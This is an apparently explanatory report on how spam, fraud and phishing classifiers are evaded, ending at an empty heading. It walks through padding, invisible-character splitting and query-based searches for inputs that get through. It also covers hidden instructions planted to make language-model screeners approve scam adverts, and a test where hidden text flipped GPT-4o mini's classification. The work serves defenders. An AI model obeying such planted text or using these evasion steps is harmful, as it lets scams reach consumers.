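# Evasion of Spam, Fraud and Other Consumer-Facing Classifiers: Attacks, Defences and the Regulator's Problem

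## How consumer-facing classifiers work and how they are attacked

Mail providers, banks, lenders, advertising networks and online marketplaces handle far more messages, payments and applications than their staff could review, so they leave most of the sorting to machine-learning models called classifiers. A classifier gives an input, such as an email or a card payment, a score or a label such as "spam" or "fraud". Engineers train it on past cases whose outcome they know, and it applies the patterns in those cases to new ones. Spammers and fraudsters change what they send when their messages stop arriving or their payments fail. Evasion means changing a bad input so that a trained classifier lets it through while the input still serves the attacker's purpose. For example, a spammer might alter an email so that it reaches the inbox but still sells a fake loan.

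Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). That total covers all consumer fraud, including scams that no classifier screened, so it gives an idea of the sums involved but does not isolate losses from evasion. It is also an undercount, because most victims never report. For 2024, when reported losses were a little over $12 billion, the FTC estimates that actual losses could have been as high as $195.9 billion.

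### What the classifiers decide

Email spam filters are the most familiar case. Gmail's filter keeps nearly 10 million spam emails a minute out of inboxes, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. Payment classifiers have to decide while the customer waits at the checkout. Radar, Stripe's fraud product for payments, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a transaction in under 100 milliseconds, according to the company's *How we built it*. Lenders run similar models on loan applications to estimate whether the applicant will repay and whether the details on the form are genuine. Advertising networks screen adverts, ideally before anyone sees them. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion adverts in 2025, and its *2025 Ads Safety Report* ties 602 million removals to the policies most closely associated with scams. A marketplace may score each new review for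 signs that the seller paid for it, and hide the ones that look bought.

All of these models work from features, which are measured properties of the input, such as a word count, the age of an account or the distance between a billing address and a delivery address. The model computes a score from the features, and someone at the firm chooses a threshold above which the system acts, for example by blocking the payment or sending it to a human reviewer. Stripe's scores run from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 65 or more counts as elevated risk and 75 or more as high risk, and by default Stripe allows the elevated-risk payments and blocks the high-risk ones. Businesses can also set their own blocking threshold for one of Stripe's fraud controls, and Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes how to test the effect on their payments before applying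 it.

A classifier's threshold determines how far an attacker must shift the score. Under Stripe's default settings, a fraudulent payment can look suspicious and still get through, as long as it scores no higher than 74.

Two rates describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of bad cases it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so one alone is not enough to judge the classifier.

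Recall is also hard to measure, because nobody counts the bad cases that get through. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, which is a claim about recall. If that is right, and Gmail blocks nearly 10 million of these messages a minute, up to about 10,000 a minute could still arrive. Google also stopped over 99% of those 8.3 billion adverts before anyone saw them, but this figure doesn't measure recall, because the 8.3 billion includes only adverts that Google eventually caught and leaves out scam adverts that were never caught.

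False positives are hard to measure because a blocked payment never completes, so the firm cannot wait to see whether the cardholder disputes it. Probably for this reason, Stripe alters the reported risk score on a small subset of payments, which lets it track its recall and false positive rate.

### A spam filter in five words

The simplest useful classifier adds up weights. Suppose a spam filter has learned weights for five words: "funding" +2.0, "credit" +1.5, "approved" +1.0, "meeting" −0.8 and "agenda" −0.7. It sums the weights of the words that appear in a message and flags the message if the total is above 3.2. The message "Credit funding approved" scores 4.5, so it goes to the spam folder.

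To get past the filter, the spammer has to lower the message's score by at least 1.3 points. The spammer can add harmless words, or hide a spam-related word from the filter while keeping it readable to a person. Some real spammers do the latter by putting an invisible character in the middle of the word.

| Version of the message | Sum | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit funding approved | 1.5 + 2.0 + 1.0 | 4.5 | flagged |
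| The same, plus "meeting" | 4.5 − 0.8 | 3.7 | flagged |
| The same, plus "meeting" and "agenda" | 4.5 − 0.8 − 0.7 | 3.0 | passes |
| The original, with "funding" hidden | 1.5 + 1.0 | 2.5 | passes |

The offer is the same in every row. The filter's weights are sensible, because funding is mentioned more often in spam and agendas more often in office mail. The filter is weak because it uses only the words of a message, which the spammer controls.

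Weights like these come naturally out of naive Bayes, the method behind many early spam filters. It counts how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate mail, and it treats every word as a separate piece of evidence (hence "naive"). The logarithm of the odds that a message is spam is then a plain sum:

log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

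If the weights in the example are natural logarithms of this kind, +2.0 for "funding" means that the word is about 7.4 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and −0.8 for "meeting" means that it is about 2.2 times as common in legitimate mail. (The filter can fold the first term, which is the same for every message, into the threshold.)

The programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter that used the spam probabilities of individual words and missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000. A year later, in *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reviewed the tricks spammers had tried against it. He wrote that spammers could get past such a filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones, and that neither was working well at that point. Adding random dictionary words did little because most were neutral. Disguising words made spam easier to catch because legitimate mail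 hardly ever contains the disguised forms. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998.

The five-word filter makes evasion look slightly easier than it is, because a hidden word scores zero only until the filter has seen the disguise often enough to learn it. Graham thought the one strategy likely to succeed was to rewrite the whole message in less spammy language. He was reassured that spammers would have to do this by hand, because their software could not ("It would take AI to do that"), but language models now can.

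### How evasion reaches honest customers

Because fraud is rare, even a classifier with a low false positive rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a payment processor handles 1,000,000 payments, 2,000 of them fraudulent, and its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier catches 1,600 frauds and misses 400. It also flags 9,980 of the 998,000 honest payments, about six for every fraud caught, so about 86% of its alarms are false.

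Now suppose the fraudsters learn to keep their payments' scores down. Recall falls, and the processor lowers its threshold until it catches 80% of fraud again. More honest payments now score above the threshold, and the false positive rate rises to 3%.

| | Before evasion | After the processor lowers the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Frauds missed | 400 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 3% |
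| Honest payments flagged | 9,980 | 29,940 |
| Share of alarms that are fraud | 13.8% | 5.1% |

The same 400 fraudulent payments get through as before, so the fraudsters are no better off, but the processor now declines 19,960 more honest payments at the till or holds them for review. It could instead leave the threshold alone and absorb the extra fraud, or hire more reviewers, but either would cost it money. A firm that reports only its recall could show an unchanged 80% while the number of honest payments it flags triples.

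Stripe's published figures are milder than the invented ones. Stripe puts fraud at about 1 in every 1,000 payments and says that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. In a million payments, there would be roughly 1,000 attempted frauds, and Radar would block roughly 1,000 legitimate payments. Even at this low error rate, the system turns away about one good customer for every attempted fraud, whether or not it catches the fraud.

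### Evasion, poisoning, extraction and prompt injection

Evasion is one of several kinds of attack on machine-learning systems, whose names are easy to confuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes attacks on a model in training from attacks on a model in use.

- **Evasion** targets a trained classifier and leaves the model itself untouched. The attacker changes only the input, and an input deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it is an adversarial example.
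- **Poisoning** corrupts the data or user feedback from which a classifier learns, for instance through false reports that honest messages are spam. Any system that retrains on what its users report has some exposure to it.
- **Model extraction** means building a working copy of a classifier from its answers to many queries. The copy does no harm to consumers by itself, but an attacker can practise on it in private.
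- **Prompt injection** is text planted in content so that a language model reading it treats it as an instruction. It became relevant to fraud defence when firms began to use language models as screeners, as Google does with its Gemini models for adverts.

An attacker can combine these methods, for example by extracting a copy of a filter and using it to plan an evasion. An attacker who has poisoned a filter may not need to evade it afterwards.

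Vassilev and colleagues describe an adversarial example as similar to the original by some measure of distance. This description fits photographs better than fraud. A spammer may rewrite a message completely, and the evasion succeeds if the new version reaches recipients and still persuades someone to send money. Similarity to the original matters only to the extent that changes might make the message less persuasive.

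### From spam filters to stop signs

Research on evasion began with email. At a spam conference at MIT in 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source mail filter POPFile, presented two attacks on his own program. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes both. The first added random words to a short spam, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second used feedback from a web bug, a remote image in each message that lets the sender detect when the recipient's mail program has loaded it. A second Bayesian filter used this feedback to learn which added words had helped messages get through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, Graham-Cumming had a small set of words that could get a spam past that user's filter.

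Graham-Cumming called the feedback attack impractical, and blocking remote images was enough to stop it. The attack probably took 10,000 messages because POPFile learned from one person's mail. The words such a filter associates with legitimate mail are the names of that person's friends and the jargon of their job, which a stranger has to discover by trial and error. A filter that a large provider trains once for all its users presumably offers less protection, because words that work on one account are more likely to work on the next. Graham-Cumming's experiment also showed that one learning system can find another's weak points using only information about which messages got through.

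*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), published the same year, models the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary, in which every change to a message has a cost and every spam delivered has a value. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that together lower the score enough to close the gap to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the delivery is worth. In the five-word example, the gap is 1.3 points. If every change costs the same, the lowest-cost option is to disguise one word, either "funding" or "credit". Disguising only "approved" would leave the score at 3.5 and the message in the spam folder.

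The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the adversary instead swapped words for synonyms, which is closer to what a spammer with something to sell would want, the filter missed 408.

The same experiment gives a small example of the trade-off between false positives and false negatives. Dalvi and colleagues considered false positives the most serious error in spam filtering, because losing a legitimate message can do far more harm than letting a spam through. When they raised the penalty for a false positive a hundredfold, the filter, when not under attack, flagged one legitimate message instead of two but missed 165 spams instead of 94.

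Their remedy was a classifier designed to detect camouflage. For each harmless-looking message, it estimates the probability that the message began as spam and that the adversary disguised it using the changes that took the least effort. When the spammer added words, this version missed 93 spams and flagged no legitimate mail, which was as good as the ordinary filter's performance without an attack. But this result rests on the strong assumption that the classifier was given the effort each change required and the exact strategy the adversary would follow. When the researchers let the two sides take repeated turns, the word-adding game never reached a stable state. The classifier began to treat words the spammer had overused as signs of spam, the spammer dropped them, and after a round of disuse the classifier treated them as innocent again.

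The field became famous only a decade later, through attacks on image classifiers. Around 2013 and 2014, researchers found that they could compute how a small change to each pixel would affect a neural network's output, then alter many pixels at once in the direction most likely to cause an error. The altered image could look unchanged to a person and still get the wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues list the best-known cases that followed: stop signs that a vision system misclassified as speed limit signs, people misidentified because of the glasses they wore, and autonomous vehicles that swerved into oncoming lanes.

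Much of the field's technique and vocabulary now comes from this work on images, but it carries over to fraud only in part. Pixel values vary smoothly, so an attacker can adjust each one by whatever tiny amount the calculation gives. A loan application has a few dozen fields, many of which take only certain values. The instalment has to match the amount and the rate, and some entries come from a credit bureau rather than the applicant. These constraints make the fraudster's task harder than the image researcher's, although it is easier in that the changes don't have to be invisible, since no person looks at most payments and applications.

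## Describing the attacker before choosing a defence

A spammer with a million messages and a borrower with one forged payslip both want to get past a classifier, but a defence against one may not work against the other. A cap on messages per account would slow the spammer but not affect the borrower. So a firm needs to describe its attackers before it spends money to stop them. Security engineers call this description a threat model. For a classifier, it should cover what the attacker wants, what they know, which features they can change, what feedback they get and how much money and effort each attempt takes.

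### What attackers want, know and can do

The NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attackers' objectives into the standard categories of breaking a system's availability, violating its integrity and compromising its privacy. Evasion violates integrity, because the classifier gives the answer that suits the attacker. An attacker can break availability by corrupting a spam filter's training data until the filter blocks so much legitimate mail that nobody can use it. Model extraction counts as a privacy attack, since it exposes confidential details of the model.

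The guide also lists six capabilities. The examples in the table are illustrations from spam and fraud.

| Capability | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| Control of the inputs to a trained model | Writing the spam, or filling in the loan form |
| Query access | Sending test messages to one's own account to see which arrive |
| Control of training data | Reporting honest messages as spam |
| Limited control of labels | Sending mail that the filter will learn from, while other people decide how to label it |
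| Control of source code | Slipping a change into a software library that the firm uses |
| Control of the model | Supplying the firm with a model that has been tampered with |

Most fraudsters have the first capability and some form of the second. Even the first is partial, because they control only the mutable features. Someone paying with a stolen card chooses the amount and the delivery address but can't change the cardholder's spending history, which the bank holds.

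A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker falls in between, and might know which features a lender uses but not how much weight it gives each one. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and the main reason to study white-box attacks is to see how a system performs in the worst case.

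Researchers use terms such as "black-box" loosely. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared definitions in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* and found one "black-box" attacker who had no knowledge of the model and no similar data, and another who already had models trained for the same task. A firm whose vendor promises resistance to black-box attacks should ask which kind of attacker the vendor tested against.

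An attacker may see the classifier's score or only its decision. The score is more useful because it shows whether a change helped even when the input is still rejected. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A spammer with a test account can easily make that many, but it is a lot for a card thief, who may lose a card or an account with each refusal.

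Real systems often give attackers less useful feedback than researchers assume. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe Facebook's spam defences as a funnel of four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike a normal user's. Only the fourth examines the post's content, the part most research attacks. A spammer has to get past all four and usually can't tell which one stopped them. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or wait before acting, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

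### Finding the cheapest input that gets through

Dalvi and colleagues modelled an adversary who knew the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and asked how well an attacker could do with queries alone. Their attacker starts with an ideal input, such as the spam they would send if there were no filter, and one input that the classifier accepts. The attacker can submit any other input but sees only its label.

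Lowd and Meek measure the attacker's cost by how far the altered input departs from the ideal one:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵢᵃ is the value of feature i in the ideal input, xᵢ is its value in the altered input, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. The attacker looks for the accepted input with the lowest total cost. Lowd and Meek ask whether the attacker can always get within a factor k of that minimum using a number of queries that grows only polynomially, rather than exponentially as it would if the attacker tried every combination.

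An attacker can do this against linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the five-word filter does. When the features are continuous quantities, the attacker needs to change only the one with the most weight per unit of cost, and can find it by searching along each feature in turn. The search can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost. When the features are yes-or-no, like the presence of a word, and every change costs the same, the attacker can always find a set of changes that costs at most twice the minimum.

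The second method works on the five-word filter, which flags messages scoring above 3.2. The spammer wants to send "Credit funding approved" and knows that "Meeting agenda" gets through. The two messages differ by five words. Starting from "Meeting agenda", the spammer undoes these differences one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes. When no further reversal works, the spammer tries to replace two of the remaining changes with a single new one.

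| Query | Words in the message | Score (hidden from the spammer) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | funding, meeting, agenda | 0.5 | passes |
| 2 | credit, funding, meeting, agenda | 2.0 | passes |
| 3 | credit, funding, approved, meeting, agenda | 3.0 | passes |
| 4 | credit, funding, approved, agenda | 3.8 | flagged |
| 5 | credit, funding, approved, meeting | 3.7 | flagged |
| 6 | credit, funding | 3.5 | flagged |
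| 7 | funding, approved | 3.0 | passes |

After five queries, the spammer has a working message with two added words. After two more, they have one that differs from the ideal by one word, the minimum, without having learned any of the weights or the threshold.

Lowd and Meek tried this on naive Bayes and maximum-entropy spam filters, both of which add up word weights. The filters were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages and had more than 250,000 features. The attacker didn't know the feature list and worked from ordinary English words. A list of 1,000 words did almost as well as one of 23,000, and Lowd and Meek judged the number of queries practical. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to a broader family, in which either the accepted inputs or the flagged ones form a region without dents or holes. The attacker can find close to the smallest change that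 evades detection without reconstructing the boundary. Keeping a model secret is therefore weak protection if anyone can query it freely.

The least realistic assumption is that every change has the same cost. Suppose disguising a word has a cost of 3, because it puts readers off, and adding a harmless word has a cost of 1. The spammer's best choice is then to add both "meeting" and "agenda", for a total of 2. Similarly, a loan applicant can type in a higher income in seconds but needs a year to make a bank account look a year older. The formula also ignores the fact that the fields of a financial record have to agree with one another. Estimating the cost of changing each feature is tedious, but it shows a defender which parts of the model an attacker can manipulate at almost no cost.

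### Working out the attacker's budget

The cost of altering an input is only part of what an attacker weighs up. Suppose a successful fraud brings in g, every attempt costs c, and a detected attempt also costs the attacker an account worth b. If the firm detects an attempt with probability p, then:

expected profit = (1 − p)g − c − pb = g − c − p(g + b)

The attacker's expected profit falls to zero when the share of attempts detected, p, reaches (g − c) / (g + b), where g is the gain from a successful attempt, c is the cost of each attempt and b is the value of the account lost on detection. With a gain of $50, a cost of $1 per attempt and an account worth $4, that is 49/54, or about 91%. If the account is worth $50, detecting 49% of attempts is enough.

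| Detection probability | Profit per attempt, $4 account | Profit per attempt, $50 account |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $32.80 | $19.00 |
| 49% | $22.54 | $0.00 |
| 70% | $11.20 | −$21.00 |
| 91% | −$0.14 | −$42.00 |

A firm that can't raise detection from 49% to 91% may still be able to make accounts harder to replace or raise the cost of each attempt. Raising the cost per attempt does more per dollar because the attacker pays it every time. Starting from the $4 account, an extra $10 per attempt lowers the required detection rate to 72%, while an extra $10 on the account lowers it to 77%. However, a measure applied to every attempt, such as an extra identity check, may also burden honest customers. Losing an account affects only the people the classifier flags, though some of them will be honest.

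The p in this formula is the probability that a particular attacker's attempt is caught, which can differ greatly from the classifier's recall. A classifier might catch 91% of all fraud but only half the attempts of one skilled group. If accounts cost $4 each, that group makes $22 per attempt.

The formula also gives a rough limit on what a fraudster can spend on research. At 91% detection, the fraudster in the example has no reason to attack. With a trick that lowers detection to 81%, each attempt would earn $5.26, so a fraudster planning 1,000 attempts could spend up to $5,260 on finding it, and one planning ten attempts could spend about $53. Large operations can therefore afford much more careful evasion than small ones.

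Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a single spam post on Facebook earns very little on average, since most people who see an advert for fake sunglasses don't buy them. Professional spammers therefore have to post a great deal, usually with automated tools, which makes their accounts behave unlike ordinary ones. A spammer could post rarely and imitate a normal user, but would seldom earn enough to justify the effort.

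### Do real attackers compute or guess?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely compute gradients, the pixel-by-pixel calculation behind the attacks on image classifiers, because simpler tricks work. In August 2022, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. This is weak evidence, since a firm may not notice a successful evasion or may prefer not to publicise it.

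Their study of a commercial phishing detector is better evidence. The detector judges by image whether a web page imitates a known brand. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a detector of this type treats pages with high scores as phishing and those with low scores as harmless, and sends the rest to human analysts. In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied gave intermediate scores to 9,174 pages connected with the 40 most commonly targeted domains. The researchers looked through 4,600 of these to find 100 that could plausibly be adversarial examples. The others they looked at were simply unlike anything in the training data.

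The 100 pages used simple tricks, some of them several, and nothing suggested that the phishers had computed gradients. They had changed the style of the company's name in 25 pages, blurred the logo in 23, cropped images in 20 and left out the company name in 16. Blurring and cropping interfere with software that reads text from images, and phishers have used such methods for decades.

However, the sample included only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page altered skilfully enough for the detector to confidently score it as harmless. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell a computed alteration from a lucky guess without asking the attacker. In the slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered their own question about whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

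Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020. The attackers wore masks, or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else. US prosecutors said a New Jersey man later wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment-benefit fraud.

A phishing page that evades a detector also has to fool its victim. Draganovic and colleagues, without mentioning phishing, showed 126 people phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector. Some of the well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised some of the others. A defender with limited time could start with the pages that deceive both the detector and people.

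Firms seem to have given little thought to attacks on their models, at least until 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues collected the surveys and interviews published up to then. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most respondents didn't know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning, and poisoning was their main worry. A year later, many developers told another team they had never thought about securing their models. Researchers who asked practitioners about countermeasures in 2022 summed up the general response as "Why do so?" These studies covered machine learning in general, not only fraud detection, and are too old to show what firms do now.

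The practitioners had an economic reason for their lack of interest. Konstantin Berlin, who ran the AI team at the security company Sophos, asked why he should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection. He added that the expensive part was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without an obvious common signature, not optimising the attack.

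*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) is similarly sceptical. It reviews supposedly real-world attacks and finds that some were carried out by academics without malice, and that it is unclear who else would want to mount them. That objection is weaker for spam and fraud, where the motive is obvious.

### People against an email filter

If attackers mostly guess, it matters how well people guess. For *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people online to play the spammer. Each participant got a spam or phishing email and had 20 chances to edit it so that it passed a filter while staying close to the original. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier using 500 words. After each try, participants learned whether the filter had caught their message and, if it hadn't, their score. They earned more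 for a higher best score, up to $5 a task.

Participants found it hard to evade the filter, which caught 77% of their submissions, although they improved with practice. Character substitutions, many of them deliberate misspellings, made up over 45% of the edits, and synonyms less than 3%. Evasion was harder when the filter's features covered more of the words in the original email. This is a reason to be cautious about the common practice of reducing a model to its most useful features, because spammers don't need to change words the filter ignores.

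In half of the design, the researchers randomly reversed 10% of the filter's decisions. This lowered the average score from 26.9 to 20.3 and raised the share of submissions caught from 77% to 82%. The misleading feedback made people much worse at evasion than that rise suggests. Random reversals alone would have reduced the share caught to about 72%, because they release more bad messages than they block. For the share to reach 82%, the underlying filter must have been catching about 90% of what people wrote.

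No mail provider could reverse one decision in ten, because it would lose a tenth of its customers' honest mail. The participants were paid volunteers with 20 tries, whereas a professional spammer has experience and far more time. Ke and colleagues also assumed that evasion was largely manual, noting that they knew of no general-purpose tool for automating it.

### When a program does the guessing

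Automation weakens several of these reassuring findings. A program can keep trying after failures that might make a person give up, and it can reduce the effect of random noise in the classifier's answers by sending the same message three times and taking the majority answer. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

A systematic attacker doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random alterations, keep the best one and repeat. Lowd and Meek's method uses no gradients, and neither did the filter that Graham-Cumming trained to find words that got spam through. Attackers could therefore still be searching systematically, despite the evidence that they don't compute gradients. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a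 study of Windows malware, argues that optimised attacks should be taken seriously because software can generate them automatically and in large numbers.

Language models probably have their largest effect on the cost that Berlin identified, the research a fraudster must pay for before the first successful attempt. They can do the rewriting that Graham expected spammers to do by hand, so a simple program can send hundreds of differently worded versions of an offer to test accounts and record which arrive. This makes the research cheaper, so evasion becomes profitable for smaller operations.

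*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still defends the sceptical view. It argues that the practical threat to network intrusion detectors comes from simple, blind changes that require neither knowledge of the model nor queries, partly because outsiders can't readily query an intrusion detector. That reason doesn't apply to consumer services, where anyone can open a mail account and test a filter. Blind changes can also do some damage by themselves. *SpacePhish Description and Resources* reports that easy changes to phishing pages, made with almost no knowledge of the detector, caused small but statistically significant drops in detection. They sometimes reduced the confidence of detectors built for a competition by more than half.

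A 2021 contest shows how expertise and automation can substitute for each other. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned scores, and the ranking favoured teams that used fewer queries. According to records obtained by Apruzzese and colleagues, four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two researchers at the security company Kaspersky, relied on detailed knowledge of web pages and finished on the last of the 42 days. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team probably automated its attempts and spent little human effort on them. Of the four, a limit of 1,000 queries would have stopped only that team.

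## How spam, phishing and scam-advert filters are evaded

A person who opens a phishing email sees letters, colours and logos, while the filter that screens it usually works from the code that tells the mail program what to draw. Two emails can look identical and have very different code. Changing only the code has almost no cost to the attacker, in Lowd and Meek's sense of the term, because the victim doesn't notice the change and the message stays just as persuasive.

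| Method | What the person sees | What the filter receives |
|---|---|---|
| Altered words | "funding" | "fun", an invisible character, "ding" |
| Added harmless text | A gift-card offer | The offer and several hundred words of a story |
| Content moved elsewhere | A QR code that leads to a fake login page | A picture inside an attachment |
| Cloaking | A fake login page | A harmless page or an error message |
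| Text addressed to a language model | A scam advert | The advert and a hidden instruction to approve it |

Language models have also made it easy to reword a message completely. The filter processes the same text that the recipient reads, but that text may be unlike anything in the filter's training data.

### Splitting words with invisible characters

Before a classifier scores a message, software splits the text into units called tokens. In the five-word filter, each token was a word. Modern text classifiers often use a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, and learn in training what each one suggests. "Funding" may be a single familiar token, but an invisible character in the middle may split it into "fun", an unknown symbol and "ding", none of which the classifier associates with loan scams. The trick fails if the software strips out invisible characters before splitting the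 text.

In September 2026, Microsoft published an account of a phishing campaign that used this trick on millions of emails. The campaign used "tag" characters from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. These were meant for labelling the language of a text, and most fonts don't draw them. They became well known in 2025 because an attacker can use them to write instructions that a language model can read and a person can't see. To find such instructions in email, Microsoft wrote a signature, or search rule, that matched any message containing tag characters. The first version also matched innocent messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. Once Microsoft had excluded those, most of the remaining matches came from security products and researchers.

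The signature matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The researchers examined a sample of the emails, which offered business loans and credit lines, and found that the sender had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding". They found no hidden instructions in the sample.

About 96% of the matches came from finance-themed domains, whose names combined a small set of words like "capital", "boost" and "guardian". There were 148 of these domains on the first day. The sender relayed the emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform, which made them harder to block by reputation. The platform also replaces the links in a message with its own tracking links, so most of the messages didn't link directly to the sender's domains. The campaign almost stopped at weekends. It peaked at 2.37 million messages on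 26 February, and by late March the weekday volume was roughly 80% lower. The use of tag characters fell sharply after 15 May, but the wider loan campaign, which had begun before the sender adopted them, continued without them.

These figures count messages that matched the signature, not messages that reached an inbox. Microsoft flagged over 99% of the messages using checks that didn't rely on the characters, including checks on the sender's reputation, the links and the message's authentication. If that share also held on the peak day, fewer than 23,700 messages got past those checks, and others may have stopped some of them.

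It is unclear whether the characters helped the sender. The sender may have used them for three months because they worked against some mail providers, or only because adding them took no effort. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own moderation reaches the same verdict on a message with or without invisible characters. If that was already true in February, the characters did not help the emails get through the platform. They also made the campaign easier to find, because ordinary mail rarely contains them, just as spellings like "V1agra" made spam easier for Graham's filter to identify.

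Text-message filters that judge only the words have fewer signals to use. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested three messaging apps, several commercial spam-checking services and a number of freely downloadable models. They registered a new SIM card so that filters could not rely on the sender's reputation, and used only alterations that survived delivery over a real phone network. Some alterations were visible, and others used invisible characters or homoglyphs (look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a"). Every system missed more than 5% of unaltered spam, and every one was vulnerable to altered messages. Salman and colleagues also cite research on why an altered text may fool one model and not another, which found that the largest factor was how each model divides text into tokens, ahead of its architecture or size.

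### Padding with text nobody sees

In the five-word example, a recipient might wonder why "meeting" and "agenda" appeared in an offer of credit. The spammer can hide these words, for example by setting their font size to zero, matching their colour to the background or placing them off the edge of the screen. Security companies call this text salting.

Hidden padding can be as long as the attacker likes, so each word only has to lower the spam score slightly. If each word of a hidden story lowers the score by 0.02 on average, 65 hidden words would get the original offer through, since it was 1.3 points over the threshold. A 400-word story would lower the score by 8 points. This works only if the filter associates the words with legitimate mail, which it mostly doesn't for random dictionary words. An attacker with a working copy of the filter, like the one researchers once built of Proofpoint's,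 can choose the words offline.

In July 2026, Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reported more than a million phishing emails padded with hidden text since April, all from a campaign offering shopping rewards and gift cards. The text included stories and project notes full of words like "puppy" and "training". The attackers hid it in several ways at once, so a security tool that undid one of them still wouldn't reveal it. Barracuda sells email security, and its figure counts only the attacks it detected, so it is unknown how many others reached their targets.

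Some attackers take their padding from mail that has presumably already passed filters. Bertiger and Wescott's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* describes two phishing emails that their employer, the email-security company Sublime Security, found in 2026. A fake cloud-storage renewal contained the text of a real Adidas newsletter, apparently copied from a public archive of marketing emails. A fake health-insurance notice contained a passage from a romance novel. Sublime's system caught both, using evidence such as brand impersonation, suspicious links and a sender who had never written before. Wescott later told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", but said he could imagine a situation in which it would. He had seen a few dozen distinct cases that week. The company can only examine emails that it or its customers have noticed, so it would miss a padded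 email that fooled everyone.

Padding an email with a newsletter about running shoes makes it resemble legitimate mail, as the random words in Graham-Cumming's 2004 experiment were meant to do. Bertiger and Wescott call this padding indirect prompt injection, although the newsletter doesn't instruct a model to do anything. The distinction matters to a firm choosing a defence, because a language model that has learned to ignore planted instructions could still be misled by several paragraphs of innocent prose.

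Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, which draws on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, describes padding aimed at other parts of a filter. One English phishing email impersonating the tool retailer Harbor Freight contained hidden French words, which confused the part of Microsoft's filter that identifies a message's language. The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, the full code of a fake Outlook password notice. The model correctly classified the email as "Request Action", but its answer changed to "Schedule Meeting" after they added a little hidden text. These two examples, one email and one test of a small model, show that hidden text can cause such errors but not how often it does.

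A filter that blocked every email with hidden content would also block legitimate mail. Marketing emails often contain invisible tracking images, and many emails carry separate layouts for phones and computers and hide the one the reader doesn't need. Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail during August 2025, but its sample consisted of emails that customers had reclassified, which are probably harder to classify than ordinary mail.

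### Rewriting by language model

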